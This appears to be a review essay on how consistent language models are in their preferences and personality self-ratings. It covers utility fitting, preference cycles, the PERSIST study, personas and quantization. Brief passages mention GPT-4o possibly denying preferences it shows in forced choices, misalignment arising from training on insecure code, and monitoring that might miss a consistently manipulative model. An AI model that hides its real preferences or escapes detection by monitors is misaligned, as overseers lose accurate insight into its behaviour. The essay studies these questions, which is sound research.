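They then retested a finding from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favor one country, and on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o again favored some countries over others on the four-point scale, but it chose "No preference" every time on the five-point scale.

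The original paper, which predates this experiment, partly answers this. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that some models keep answering "A", or keep answering "B", whichever outcome comes first. They argued that models use this habit to express indifference. Averaging over the two orders turned the habit into a 50–50 choice, and the fitted utilities then predicted other choices better. But this argument doesn't explain the ranking of countries, because an indifferent model should split 50–50 on every pair of countries.

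GPT-4o seems to prefer some countries when it has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues noted that it may deny such preferences if asked outright, and choosing "No preference" could be another denial, since that is what an admirable respondent would say. Alternatively, the forced choice may create a preference that the model shows nowhere else. Khan and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It covers only one topic, and because it tests only one model, its results don't contradict the trend with capability. They do show that a low rate of cycles in one format doesn't guarantee consistency across formats.

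*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also reports large inconsistencies between different forms of question. It makes the fair point that people are inconsistent about what they would pay for things, so anyone using models in place of people needs to know whether the models are less consistent.

### Tests of current models

The trend with capability has mostly held in newer models. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to carry out the task they chose, such as answering one of two questions from a website, so that each choice had a consequence. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle.

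Some of this trend comes from weak models that tend to choose whichever option is in a particular position. When the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions. For a second set of tasks, drawn from real occupations, it was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. The researchers prefer the unfiltered figures because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That seems right for predicting what a model will choose, but a model that picks option A because of its position provides little evidence about whether larger models have better-ordered preferences.

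Small models can now do well on these tests. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman repeated the utility-fitting procedure with seven recent models. The fitted utilities predicted 93.6% of the remaining choices for Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters, and 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster scored models on transitivity, the absence of cycles in their preferences. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 0.957, and Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models scored a perfect 1.000. But models still chose differently between two options when a third was added that was clearly worse than one of them, which would not happen if they judged each option purely on its own merits.

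High scores like these can coexist with quite unstable rankings. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five current models, with reasoning turned off, which of two moral violations was worse. Each set of violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity. In 60% of the sets, the violations could be ranked so that, for every pair, the model judged the higher-ranked one worse at least half the time. When the threshold was nine times in ten, this was possible for only 13% of the sets.

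This result is closer to Mazeika and colleagues' than it looks. Seven items contain 35 triples, and a single cycle is enough to rule out a ranking. If every triple independently had a 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 30% of sets would contain at least one. The difficulty of the choices also matters. A list that includes both kayaks and asteroid impacts will produce many lopsided comparisons, on which even a fairly inconsistent model will rarely change its answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found something similar with choices between short-term and long-term options. Among the 30 models tested, several families often reversed their choice when the options swapped places, most often at intermediate time horizons of one to five years.

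Wasson and colleagues' results on order are harder to reconcile with stable preferences. Presenting the same two violations in reverse order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 was unaffected in three of its six cases, while the other four models were unaffected in only one of their 24. When the researchers averaged all of each model's choices, four of the five models had a ranking without cycles. These four rankings were nearly the same, but they matched none of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders before fitting utilities, so some of the coherence they found may have come from the averaging.

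Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that cycles can arise from a model switching between rankings, rather than from random errors. Suppose that on each run a model follows one of three rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, with equal probability. Each ranking is consistent, but over many runs the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

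They found a similar cycle when GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, chose whom a runaway car should hit. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven open models, noise around a single ranking couldn't account for the inconsistencies, and a mixture of rankings often predicted choices better. The effective number of rankings didn't track model size. For the car dilemmas, it was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.4 for OLMo 3 7B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

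If this explanation is right, a model might have several coherent dispositions and switch between them. But only 22% of Wasson and colleagues' sets fitted a mixture of rankings, fewer than fitted a single ranking, so the explanation may not extend to other models or moral choices. Chawla and colleagues also found cycles in answers about the half-lives of isotopes, and a model's ignorance seems at least as likely to cause these as competing values.

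### Whether newer assistants are less coherent

In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist (2026) reports the impression that newer models have less coherent characters than older ones, even though they are generally more capable. The blogger finds older chat models templated and generic, whereas models like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 vary their style more and change direction suddenly. nostalgebraist perceives a similar difference in personality.

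This is one observer's impression, as the title makes clear, and it concerns free conversation, which the preference tests don't measure. The impression and the test results could both be right. A bland model that gives everyone the same kind of reply will seem consistent, and training that makes its writing livelier may also make its character less uniform.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on how evenly they handle politically opposed requests. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4 scored 40.8%, GPT-5 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. Claude Opus models improved from 36.5% to 51.8% over several releases, while Grok fell from 67.5% with version 4.1 Fast to 48.4% with version 4.3. Newer models have not become steadily more or less consistent on this measure, though even-handedness is a narrow kind of consistency.

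### Size or training

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenge the claim that coherence emerges with scale. Their test rests on a simple idea: if a model prefers a horse to a kayak, it should also prefer a healthier horse to the kayak. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed statements. A model passed a comparison if improving the outcome never made the model choose it less often. These are the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

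| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model did best in both conditions, and reasoning helped Nano enough to beat the full-sized model without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, passed 60.0% of comparisons. Training appeared to matter a great deal. The base version of GLM-4.5 passed 10.1%, while the tuned version passed 79.5% with reasoning off.

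A flaw in the measure probably exaggerates this last gap. A model that gives the same answer for all seven versions passes, because its rate of choosing the outcome never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, although on average its choices hardly responded to the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues scored the GLM base model from its probabilities, so a very slight dip can make it fail. On a second measure, which tolerates small dips, the base model scored 0.964 and the tuned one 0.957. Tuning clearly made GLM's choices more decisive, but this experiment doesn't show that it made them much better ordered.

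Serapio-García and colleagues' comparisons of same-sized models are therefore better evidence for the effect of training, and *The Personality Illusion* also found steadier self-reports after instruction tuning. Size seems to help a tuned model up to a point, perhaps because a very small model struggles to follow the question. Flan-PaLM had gained most of the benefit by 62 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-9B's results suggest that much smaller models can now reach that point, at least on forced choices. Beyond it, a larger model may have different preferences rather than more consistent ones. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) found that nine open models' choices about flights, restaurants and products were robust to changes in wording and order, but differed considerably between model families and sizes.

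Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation makes small models more coherent than the larger ones they learn from, which would explain why GPT-5.4 Mini did so well, but they didn't test this. A direct test would train two models of the same size, one on a larger model's outputs and one on ordinary data, and compare how coherent their choices are.

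## The PERSIST study: reordered questions, larger models, reasoning and personas

Most of the experiments on model size measured consistency across different questionnaires or choices. In a simpler study called PERSIST ("PERsonality Stability in Synthetic Text"), published in 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference, Tosato and colleagues gave the same models the same personality questionnaires hundreds of times, changed the conditions one by one, and recorded how much the answers varied. They concluded that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behavior, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

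### How the experiments worked

The paper's abstract gives the number of models as 25, but its methods section gives 29. The abstract seems to leave out two GPT-OSS and two Claude models. Most of the experiments used 23 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. According to the methods section, the study used the GPT-OSS and Claude models, along with two DeepSeek models, only in its tests of reasoning.

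Each model rated the 44 statements of the BFI and the 27 of the SD-3. The researchers presented the statements one at a time and normally kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation. The prompt, which Tosato and colleagues print in the longer version of the paper, required a single digit from 1 to 5 and included the line "Don't overthink it." The researchers shuffled the statements into 250 random orders, so each model gave 71 × 250 = 17,750 ratings per condition, or about 408,000 across 23 models. With five personas and the other conditions, the total passed two million.

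The other conditions used 100 paraphrases of each statement, used questionnaires rewritten for language models, removed the conversation history, or turned on step-by-step reasoning. The main outcome was the question-level standard deviation, which measures how much the answers to a statement typically varied across runs.

The researchers discarded a whole run if it contained even one unusable answer. A model that gave unusable answers 1% of the time would lose about a third of its runs on the 44-item inventory, since 0.99⁴⁴ ≈ 0.64. If the discarded runs also tended to be the erratic ones, this rule would make weak models look steadier than they are.

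Outside the reasoning tests, PERSIST used a temperature of 0. If each question had its own conversation, the model would receive the same input whatever the order and should give the same answer. The study's "order effect" therefore comes from the earlier questions and the model's own earlier answers, and it would not appear when someone asks a single question in a fresh conversation.

### What a standard deviation of 0.3 means

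The best-known result is that even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. (An earlier draft gave 0.4.) At most two models are that large, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The charts on model size include DeepSeek-V3, even though the methods section assigns it to the reasoning tests.

To see how large 0.3 is, suppose a model's answer to one statement is always one of two adjacent ratings, and that it gives the less common one in a share *p* of its runs. The standard deviation is then

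σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

If a model rates itself 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth, then *p* = 0.1 and the standard deviation is √0.09 = 0.3.

Larger jumps would have to be rarer. The model would switch in about one run in 43 if the two ratings were two points apart, and in about one run in 177 if they were 1 and 5. The figure is also an average over many statements. One model could reach it by moving its rating of every statement by a point in one run in ten. Another could reach it by being equally likely to give either of two adjacent ratings on 60% of the statements and never changing its rating on the other 40%. The second model would be much less predictable on some topics than on others, and the average wouldn't show this.

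A standard deviation of 0.3 isn't evidence of dramatic changes in a model's answers, though some statements may well produce them. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the mean could appear as sudden shifts in behavior, with serious consequences in sensitive uses. In the nine-in-ten example, the average is 4.1, so a rating of 5 is 0.9 points, or exactly three standard deviations, above it. That rating is a move from "agree" to "strongly agree", and it happens in one run in ten.

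### From single answers to trait scores

A trait score varies less between runs than the answers it averages, because high and low answers partly cancel out. If *n* answers vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. A trait on these questionnaires has about nine statements, so a standard deviation of 0.3 for each answer would shrink to 0.3/√9 = 0.1 for the trait score.

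The shared history makes independence doubtful. Suppose a run happens to open with statements about quarrels, tension and carelessness. All the later answers follow that same opening, and it may push them in the same direction. If the deviations of any two answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the average has a standard deviation of

σ √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*).

With nine answers and σ = 0.3, this gives 0.16 for *ρ* = 0.2, 0.22 for *ρ* = 0.5 and 0.3 for *ρ* = 1, where averaging has no effect.

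Shared drift can also cancel out in the trait score. If the opening makes a model more likely to agree with every statement, the reverse-coded statements offset much of the rise in its ratings, and the trait score might vary by less than 0.1. Reverse-coded statements would not offset a drift towards flattering answers.

Averaging seems to help in practice. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models and a set of questionnaires that happened to repeat some statements. Three statements appeared twice with identical prompts, and the two ratings matched only 70.5% of the time. Another 35 statements appeared in two different questionnaires on the same response scale. When each model's two sets of answers to those 35 statements were averaged separately, the two averages had a correlation of 0.915 across models.

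### How much people's answers move

Tosato and colleagues contrast language models with people, who they say "maintain relatively stable self-representations across contexts". But they didn't retest any people. The human figures in their charts measure how much people differ from one another, not how much one person's answers change.

Other studies allow a rough comparison with people. If people's scores have a standard deviation of *s* and correlate at *r* across two sessions, one person's score typically strays from that person's own average by about *s*√(1 − *r*). In a sample of 300 American undergraduates, *s* for the five BFI traits ranged from 0.56 to 0.73, so 0.65 is a reasonable middle value. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* gives BFI retest correlations of 0.69 to about 0.90, from several studies with intervals of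 two weeks to three months. A person's trait score would then stray by 0.2 to 0.36 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for a model whose single answers vary by 0.3.

People's answers to single statements are also less steady than their trait scores. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022), 416 people filled in a six-trait questionnaire twice, 13 days apart. The median retest correlation was 0.88 for whole traits and 0.65 for single statements. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports 0.61 for survey questions after about four weeks. If people's ratings of a statement have a standard deviation of one point, a retest correlation of 0.65 means one person's rating varies by about √0.35 ≈ 0.6 points, twice the figure for the largest models.

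This comparison somewhat favors the models, because the people had weeks in which their moods and circumstances could change, whereas the models only got the questions in a new order. People asked again within the hour would probably repeat themselves more closely, partly from memory. Question order also affects people's answers. *Examining the Role of Item Sequencing of the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire‐15* describes experiments in which people's answers to later items were more closely related to their total score than their answers to earlier ones, especially when the people were less focused. The 0.3 is a real imperfection in a system with no moods, but it doesn't show that the largest models describe themselves less steadily than people do.

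### Larger models and the end of the scale

Variation fell as model size increased. Larger models playing the assistant also rated themselves higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the three dark traits. Some of their scores were outside the usual human range.

Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that the second trend may partly explain the first because, as in their workshop paper, ratings near the end of the scale have less room to vary. If a model's leaning on a statement varies between 3.3 and 3.7 across runs and is rounded to the nearest whole number, its ratings will alternate between 3 and 4. A leaning that varies between 5.3 and 5.7 is just as unsteady, but the rating will always be 5 because that is the scale's maximum.

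Perplexity provides some evidence on this. It measures how unexpected a model's output is according to the model's own probabilities. For an answer that consists of one token with probability *p*,

perplexity = exp(−log *p*) = 1/*p*.

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave its answer a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means a probability of 0.5. A model with no preference among the five ratings would have a perplexity of 5.

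Perplexity showed no relationship with model size. If strong leanings pushed larger models' ratings to the end of the scale, those models should assign very high probabilities to ratings of 1 or 5, and their perplexity should be lower. The result suggests that extreme ratings don't fully explain the larger models' consistency, and that these models chose the same rating more reliably without giving it a much higher probability. The evidence isn't decisive, because small models are sometimes overconfident, which could hide a real difference. Comparing large and small models only on statements where their average ratings are similar would help.

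Perplexity and variation were also correlated, at 0.465. This makes sense because when a model gives two ratings nearly equal probability, a small change in the preceding text can change which one it picks.

### Reasoning: surer answers that agree less

The researchers ran OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and variation increased with effort. They also compared reasoning with direct answers in seven Qwen3 models, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and in DeepSeek, where R1 reasons and V3 does not. Variation was higher with reasoning in all of these families. Perplexity fell in the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models and did not clearly change in DeepSeek. (Claude's probabilities weren't available.)

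Tosato and colleagues attribute the extra variation to models producing different justifications on different runs, which lead to different ratings. They call the combination of lower perplexity and higher variation paradoxical, but a small example shows how the two can occur together.

Suppose a model that answers directly gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, whatever the order of the questions, and that the software always picks the more probable rating. The answer is always 4, so the standard deviation is 0, and the perplexity is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. Now suppose the model reasons first, and its reasoning favors 4 in seven runs out of ten and 5 in the other three. Because it has already argued for a rating, it gives that rating a probability of 0.99. The perplexity falls to 1.01, while the standard deviation rises to √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.46. Perplexity here measures how well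 the rating fits the reasoning just before it, not whether the next run will produce the same reasoning.

Two other studies support this account. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models a knowledge exam with more than 15,000 questions. All seven assigned a higher probability to their chosen answer after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the answer was wrong. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model's confidence in a wrong measurement rose steadily as its reasoning converged on that measurement. They call this "implicit answer conditioning" and recommend generating several answers and counting how many agree, because agreement still predicted correctness well when the answer's probability no longer did.

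The temperature setting makes it harder to tell whether reasoning itself makes self-ratings less stable. The researchers ran these tests at 0.6, both with and without reasoning, because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. A direct answer involves one random choice of token, while 300 tokens of reasoning involve 300 such choices, any of which could change the argument's direction. So some of the extra variation would appear even if the questions always came in the same order.

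Repeated runs in a fixed order would show how much of the variation comes from question order. If a reasoning model had a standard deviation of 0.5 with shuffled questions and 0.4 without shuffling, and the two sources of variation were independent, the order would account for a standard deviation of √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3. The figures from the reasoning tests also can't be compared directly with the 0.3 for large models, because the temperatures differed.

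There are two smaller reasons for caution. R1 and V3 were trained differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. And in the earlier draft, which covered fewer models, Tosato and colleagues found no clear change in variation on the original questionnaires when the models reasoned. The final results are good evidence that reasoning doesn't automatically make a model's self-description more stable, but weaker evidence that it makes it less stable. Reasoning may have a different effect when models are playing a character.

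### Conversation history

To measure the effect of conversation history, the researchers compared questionnaires given as one long conversation with questionnaires in which every question started a new conversation. They used the paraphrased statements, since shuffling the questions has no effect without history. Keeping the history greatly increased variation in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and reduced it in the four larger ones.

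One plausible reason is that small models imitate the pattern of the preceding ratings, so unusual early ratings affect the rest of the run, whereas larger models use their earlier answers to describe themselves consistently. Another is that the large models inferred the purpose of the questions. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave more flattering ratings when it could see several personality questions at once. If conversation history pushes large models towards the ends of the scale, that alone will make their answers vary less. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

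The four larger models (Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B) come from only two developers. Tosato and colleagues report a *p*-value below 0.001 for this group, which means that a difference this consistent would occur less than once in a thousand times if history had no effect. Four models can't provide that much evidence by themselves. Even if all four changed in the same direction, the probability of that happening by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Their earlier draft shows that the *p*-value is so small because they treated every statement in every model as a separate observation, which gave 4 × 71 = 284 observations.

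It is fairly certain that conversation history made these four models' answers to these statements more stable, but much less certain that it does so for large models in general. The trend across all 23 models is better evidence for that, with a rank correlation of −0.51 between model size and the effect of history (*p* ≈ 0.013).

The effect of keeping the conversation history also depends on how many questions a model gets at once. In their 2024 workshop paper, Tosato and colleagues found that keeping the history increased variation when models got 11 BFI questions at a time. When the questions came one by one, doing so made small models very erratic but steadied large ones, as in the later study.

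### New wording and statements written for models

Paraphrasing the statements in addition to shuffling them increased variation in the four large models but made no clear difference in the 19 smaller ones. The smaller models may already have varied so much that new wording added little. It is also hard to write 100 paraphrases that all mean the same thing. Someone who agrees that they are "reserved" could reasonably disagree that they are "distant", and a model that reacts to such differences is interpreting the words accurately.

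The study did not vary the order of the answer options, which may matter more than the changes it tested. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports tests of four models on six sets of questions. The consistency score was 0.913 after paraphrasing but 0.407 after reordering the options. Lee and colleagues likewise found that reversing the options changed most of the BFI answers in older models. PERSIST always listed the ratings from 1 to 5, so it may underestimate how much a model's self-description depends on layout.

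One objection to these results is that the questions make no sense for a language model, which has no obvious way to decide whether it is "depressed, blue". Tosato and colleagues therefore wrote new versions of both questionnaires. That item became "Focuses on negative aspects", and an SD-3 statement about being willing to say whatever it takes became "Truth is secondary to reaching a goal." The new versions produced about as much variation as the originals, and higher perplexity.

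This makes it less likely that ill-fitting questions cause the instability, but the rewriting was uneven. In the questionnaires printed with the draft, six of the 27 dark-trait statements are identical in both versions. Others changed meaning. For example, "I have never gotten into trouble with the law" became "Upholding the law is vital for society", which turns a report about the past into a moral opinion. The researchers describe the new questionnaires as preliminary checks that still need validation.

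### Personas that steady or unsettle the ratings

The assistant was the baseline for the other four personas. The appendix to the longer version by Tosato and colleagues gives these comparisons:

| Persona | Variation compared with the assistant | Perplexity compared with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Buddhist monk | Lower | Lower |
| Teacher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Antisocial person | No clear difference | No clear difference |
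| Person with schizophrenia | Higher | Higher |

All four personas changed the trait scores in the expected directions. The monk and the teacher scored lower than the assistant on undesirable traits, and the two clinical personas scored higher.

The prompts may explain much of the difference in stability. In the 2024 workshop paper, Tosato and colleagues described the assistant in a single sentence, "You are a helpful assistant." The monk's description filled two paragraphs and mentioned compassion, measured speech and inner peace, which leaves little doubt about how to answer statements about quarrels, stress and revenge. In the schizophrenia prompt, the researchers asked the model to let its answers reflect "fragmented thoughts". If they reused these prompts, a model that varied more while playing this character was arguably following its instructions.

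In their discussion, Tosato and colleagues write that misaligned personas increase inconsistency, and suggest that inconsistency could therefore be a warning sign of misalignment, meaning goals or behavior that conflict with what the developers intended. The results don't fit this well. The antisocial persona, who enjoys manipulating people and feels no remorse, comes closest to a misaligned one, but it showed no clear increase in inconsistency. The increase came from the schizophrenia persona, whose description is about illness rather than bad intentions. A monitoring system built on this idea might miss a model that was consistently manipulative.

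### Whether the architecture is to blame

A model's architecture is its fixed design, meaning how many layers it has, how they are connected, and what calculation each one performs. Training sets the weights within that design. If the architecture made stable traits impossible, neither training nor prompting could produce them, and developers would need to invent a different kind of model.

One reason to attribute the instability to the architecture is that it appeared in every model family and at every size, and neither reasoning nor rewritten questions removed it. A language model also works out each answer anew from the text in its context, so it makes sense that different preceding text leads to different answers.

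But the experiments didn't vary the architecture while holding training constant, or the reverse, so they can't show which of the two is responsible. The study also points to factors other than architecture. The monk prompt reduced variation without any change to the model, and Tosato and colleagues propose that the likely cause of the variation is training on diverse internet text, which produces models that can simulate many personalities at once.

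Further training can greatly change a model's stability without changing its architecture. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had GPT-4o play 100 personas and rate each statement in the 44-item BFI ten times per persona. Robustness, a measure of how closely the repeated ratings agree, fell by 77% after further training on insecure code and by 57% after training on secure code. Training can also increase stability. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) reports that training models on personality reduced the standard deviation of their questionnaire scores by about 15 to 33%.

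Newer models also differ widely in repeatability. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered two survey questions on behalf of 340 people, ten times each. Repeated answers correlated at 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other for GPT-5.4-mini, but at 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt was identical each time, which is a much easier test than shuffling the questions. Still, the models in PERSIST date from 2025 or earlier, and differences this large make it risky to assume that its figures apply to later models.

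The inference from unstable ratings to unsafe behavior is weaker still. Tosato and colleagues warn that models may change their approach during therapy or give inconsistent medical and financial advice, but they measured only self-report, which they list as a limitation. Kocielnik and colleagues found almost no relationship between models' Big Five self-ratings and their behavior in tasks that called for deliberate choice. A model's answer to whether it is a reliable worker might vary between "agree" and "strongly agree" even if it gives every patient the same advice.

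## Quantization: storing a model's weights in fewer bits

PERSIST changed the text around each question and kept the models the same. Quantization changes a model's weights, so the model can answer a question differently even when the input is identical. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) points out that almost every widely used language model runs in quantized form, yet developers evaluate the full-precision original and rarely recheck the compressed version. If compression changed a model's traits, users would encounter traits that had not been tested.

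Quantization saves memory. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so 70 billion of them need 140 gigabytes, compared with 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *When Personality Meets Quantization* that LLaMA 3.1 70B can run on a single A6000 graphics card at 4 bits but typically needs four at 16 bits.

### How rounding changes an answer

A weight stored in *n* bits can take at most 2ⁿ different values, which is 65,536 for 16 bits, 16 for 4 bits and 4 for 2 bits. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, replaces each weight with the closest available value.

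Suppose the weights in one part of a model lie between −0.75 and 0.75, and the available values are evenly spaced across that range. With 4 bits, the values are 0.1 apart (−0.75, −0.65 and so on), so a weight of 0.43 is stored as 0.45. With 2 bits, the only values are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so the same weight is stored as 0.25. The largest possible rounding error is 0.25 with 2 bits, 0.05 with 4 bits and about 0.003 with 8 bits.

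Now imagine a tiny model that scores each possible answer by adding two weights, then gives the answer with the highest score:

| Answer | Original weights | Score | Weights at 4 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.39, 0.28 | **0.67** | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.42, 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.45, 0.25 | **0.70** |
| Disagree | 0.12, −0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15, −0.05 | 0.10 |

Rounding turned a 0.03 lead for "agree" over "neither" into a deficit of 0.10. Each weight moves by at most 0.05, so a score can move by at most 0.10, and rounding can't reverse a lead of more than 0.20. "Disagree" was too far behind for rounding to put it first. In a real model, the errors pass through dozens of layers and there is no such simple limit, but the answers with the narrowest leads should still flip first.

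Quantization rounds the weights once, before anyone uses the model, and they stay fixed afterwards. At temperature 0, the compressed model should therefore give the same answer to a given prompt every time. Quantization replaces the original model with a slightly different one, rather than adding variation between runs as a high temperature does. The new model might be just as stable as the original and still give different answers.

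Most developers use more careful methods than round-to-nearest. GPTQ chooses each layer's rounded values to keep the layer's output close to the original, and AWQ reduces the rounding error in the weights that matter most for typical inputs.

### Flips that cancel out

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that the first answers to change are those with only a narrow lead over the alternatives. The researchers compressed ten tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in five ways each and compared the 50 compressed models' answers with the originals' on about 85,000 questions about social bias. Social bias isn't a personality trait, but most of the questions resemble questionnaire items in that they have a fixed list of options, and the researchers took the most probable one as the model's answer.

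Normalized entropy measures a model's uncertainty about a question. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. On a question with two options, an entropy of 0.33 means the more likely option has a probability of about 0.94, and 0.66 means about 0.83. In the study, answers with an entropy above 0.66 changed 10 to 20% of the time after quantization, while those below 0.33 changed less than 2% of the time on most question sets.

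Something else could explain this, such as bad wording in the questions that leave models uncertain. Hua and colleagues therefore trained a small Qwen model to be more or less certain about some of the questions before they compressed it. The less certain they made it, the more of its answers flipped. They acknowledge that the training may have changed other things too, but the result strongly suggests that uncertainty helps cause the flips.

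In some cases, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased after quantization, but the overall bias score did not change significantly because the switches went in both directions and cancelled out. Opposite changes in individual answers can cancel out in a trait score in the same way.

The 21% is probably too high. It comes from open-ended conversations in which another model, Llama Guard, classified each reply as biased or unbiased. When the researchers checked Llama Guard on three other sets of open-ended questions, only 64% of the flips it had flagged were real. On two sets with fixed options, which don't need a classifier, 13 to 14% of responses flipped.

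Overall bias scores changed significantly far more often at 4 bits (9 to 13% of cases, depending on the method) than at 8 bits (about 2%). Unlike in PERSIST, model size made no consistent difference. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, a model with 14 billion parameters was no less affected by quantization than one with half a billion.

### Sixteen types from sixty questions

Fu and colleagues looked at personality directly, using a test in the style of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. It sorts respondents on four either-or dimensions:

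| Dimension | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| E / I | Extraversion: energy from company | Introversion: energy from solitude |
| S / N | Sensing: concrete facts | Intuition: patterns and possibilities |
| T / F | Thinking: decisions by logic | Feeling: decisions by values and people |
| J / P | Judging: plans and structure | Perceiving: flexibility |

The four letters together make one of 16 types, such as ENFJ. The 60 items come from the website 16Personalities, and 11 of them belong to a fifth scale that has no effect on the four letters. For each of the other items, a respondent picks one of seven options, which count from +3 ("Agree") to −3 ("Disagree"). The total for a dimension is

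*S* = Σ *yᵢ sᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is the points for item *i* and *yᵢ* is +1 or −1, depending on which side agreement supports. On the first dimension, a positive total gives an E and a negative one an I.

Reducing the total to a letter discards most of the information. Twelve items count towards E or I, so the total can be anywhere from −36 to 36. If quantization cut a model's total from 36 to 1, the model would still be classified as E. But if the total fell from 1 to −1, the classification would change to I, even though this takes only one answer moving from "Partially Agree" to "Partially Disagree". Whether the type changes is therefore weak evidence of how much quantization changed the model's answers.

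The items aren't balanced either. On the first dimension, agreement counts towards E on seven of the twelve items and towards I on the other five. The split is also 7 to 5 in favor of N and of J, and 8 to 5 in favor of F. A respondent who answered "Agree" to every item would come out as an ENFJ.

Fu and colleagues tested six tuned models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In their original 16-bit form and without a persona, four came out as ENFJ and two as ENTJ. The researchers conjecture that post-training produces the warm, organized ENFJ character because it resembles the assistant persona. They may be right, but agreement bias, the tendency to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content, would also produce ENFJ. Meyer and colleagues found that this kind of bias accounts for most of the differences between models on Big Five questionnaires.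 A habit of giving flattering answers would produce ENFJ too, since most people would like to be warm and organized.

Each model had three compressed versions: GPTQ at 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits, and one at 2 bits. Five of the 18 versions had a different type from their original, and in every case only the T/F letter changed. Three of the five were versions of Qwen2.5 14B. This fits with totals near zero on the T/F dimension, where a few narrowly decided answers determine the letter, but the published types don't show how large the totals were.

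The models answered with a single letter from A to G, and the researchers took the most probable one, which removes the randomness of sampling. Each version took the test once, in one wording, so the results can show whether the versions agree with one another, but not whether any version's answers would stay stable under PERSIST's shuffling.

### Where in the network the answer forms

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one below. LLaMA 3.1 8B has 32. Fu and colleagues converted the output of every layer into probabilities for the seven options, as if the model had to answer at that point. For each layer they then calculated the entropy,

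*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

and the gap between the two most probable options. Up to about layer 21, the probabilities were spread out and the gap was small. From about layer 22 upwards, one option pulled ahead. The 4-bit versions followed the same course, while 2-bit versions settled on an answer later or less smoothly.

Rounding errors would have to overcome the gap at the last layer, so these measurements connect the test to the mechanism. The researchers also liken the process to a person whose view of themselves is ambivalent before it becomes stable. This comparison seems a stretch, because the part of the model that turns a layer's output into probabilities was trained to do so only for the last layer. An earlier layer might contain a clear preference that this part can't decode.

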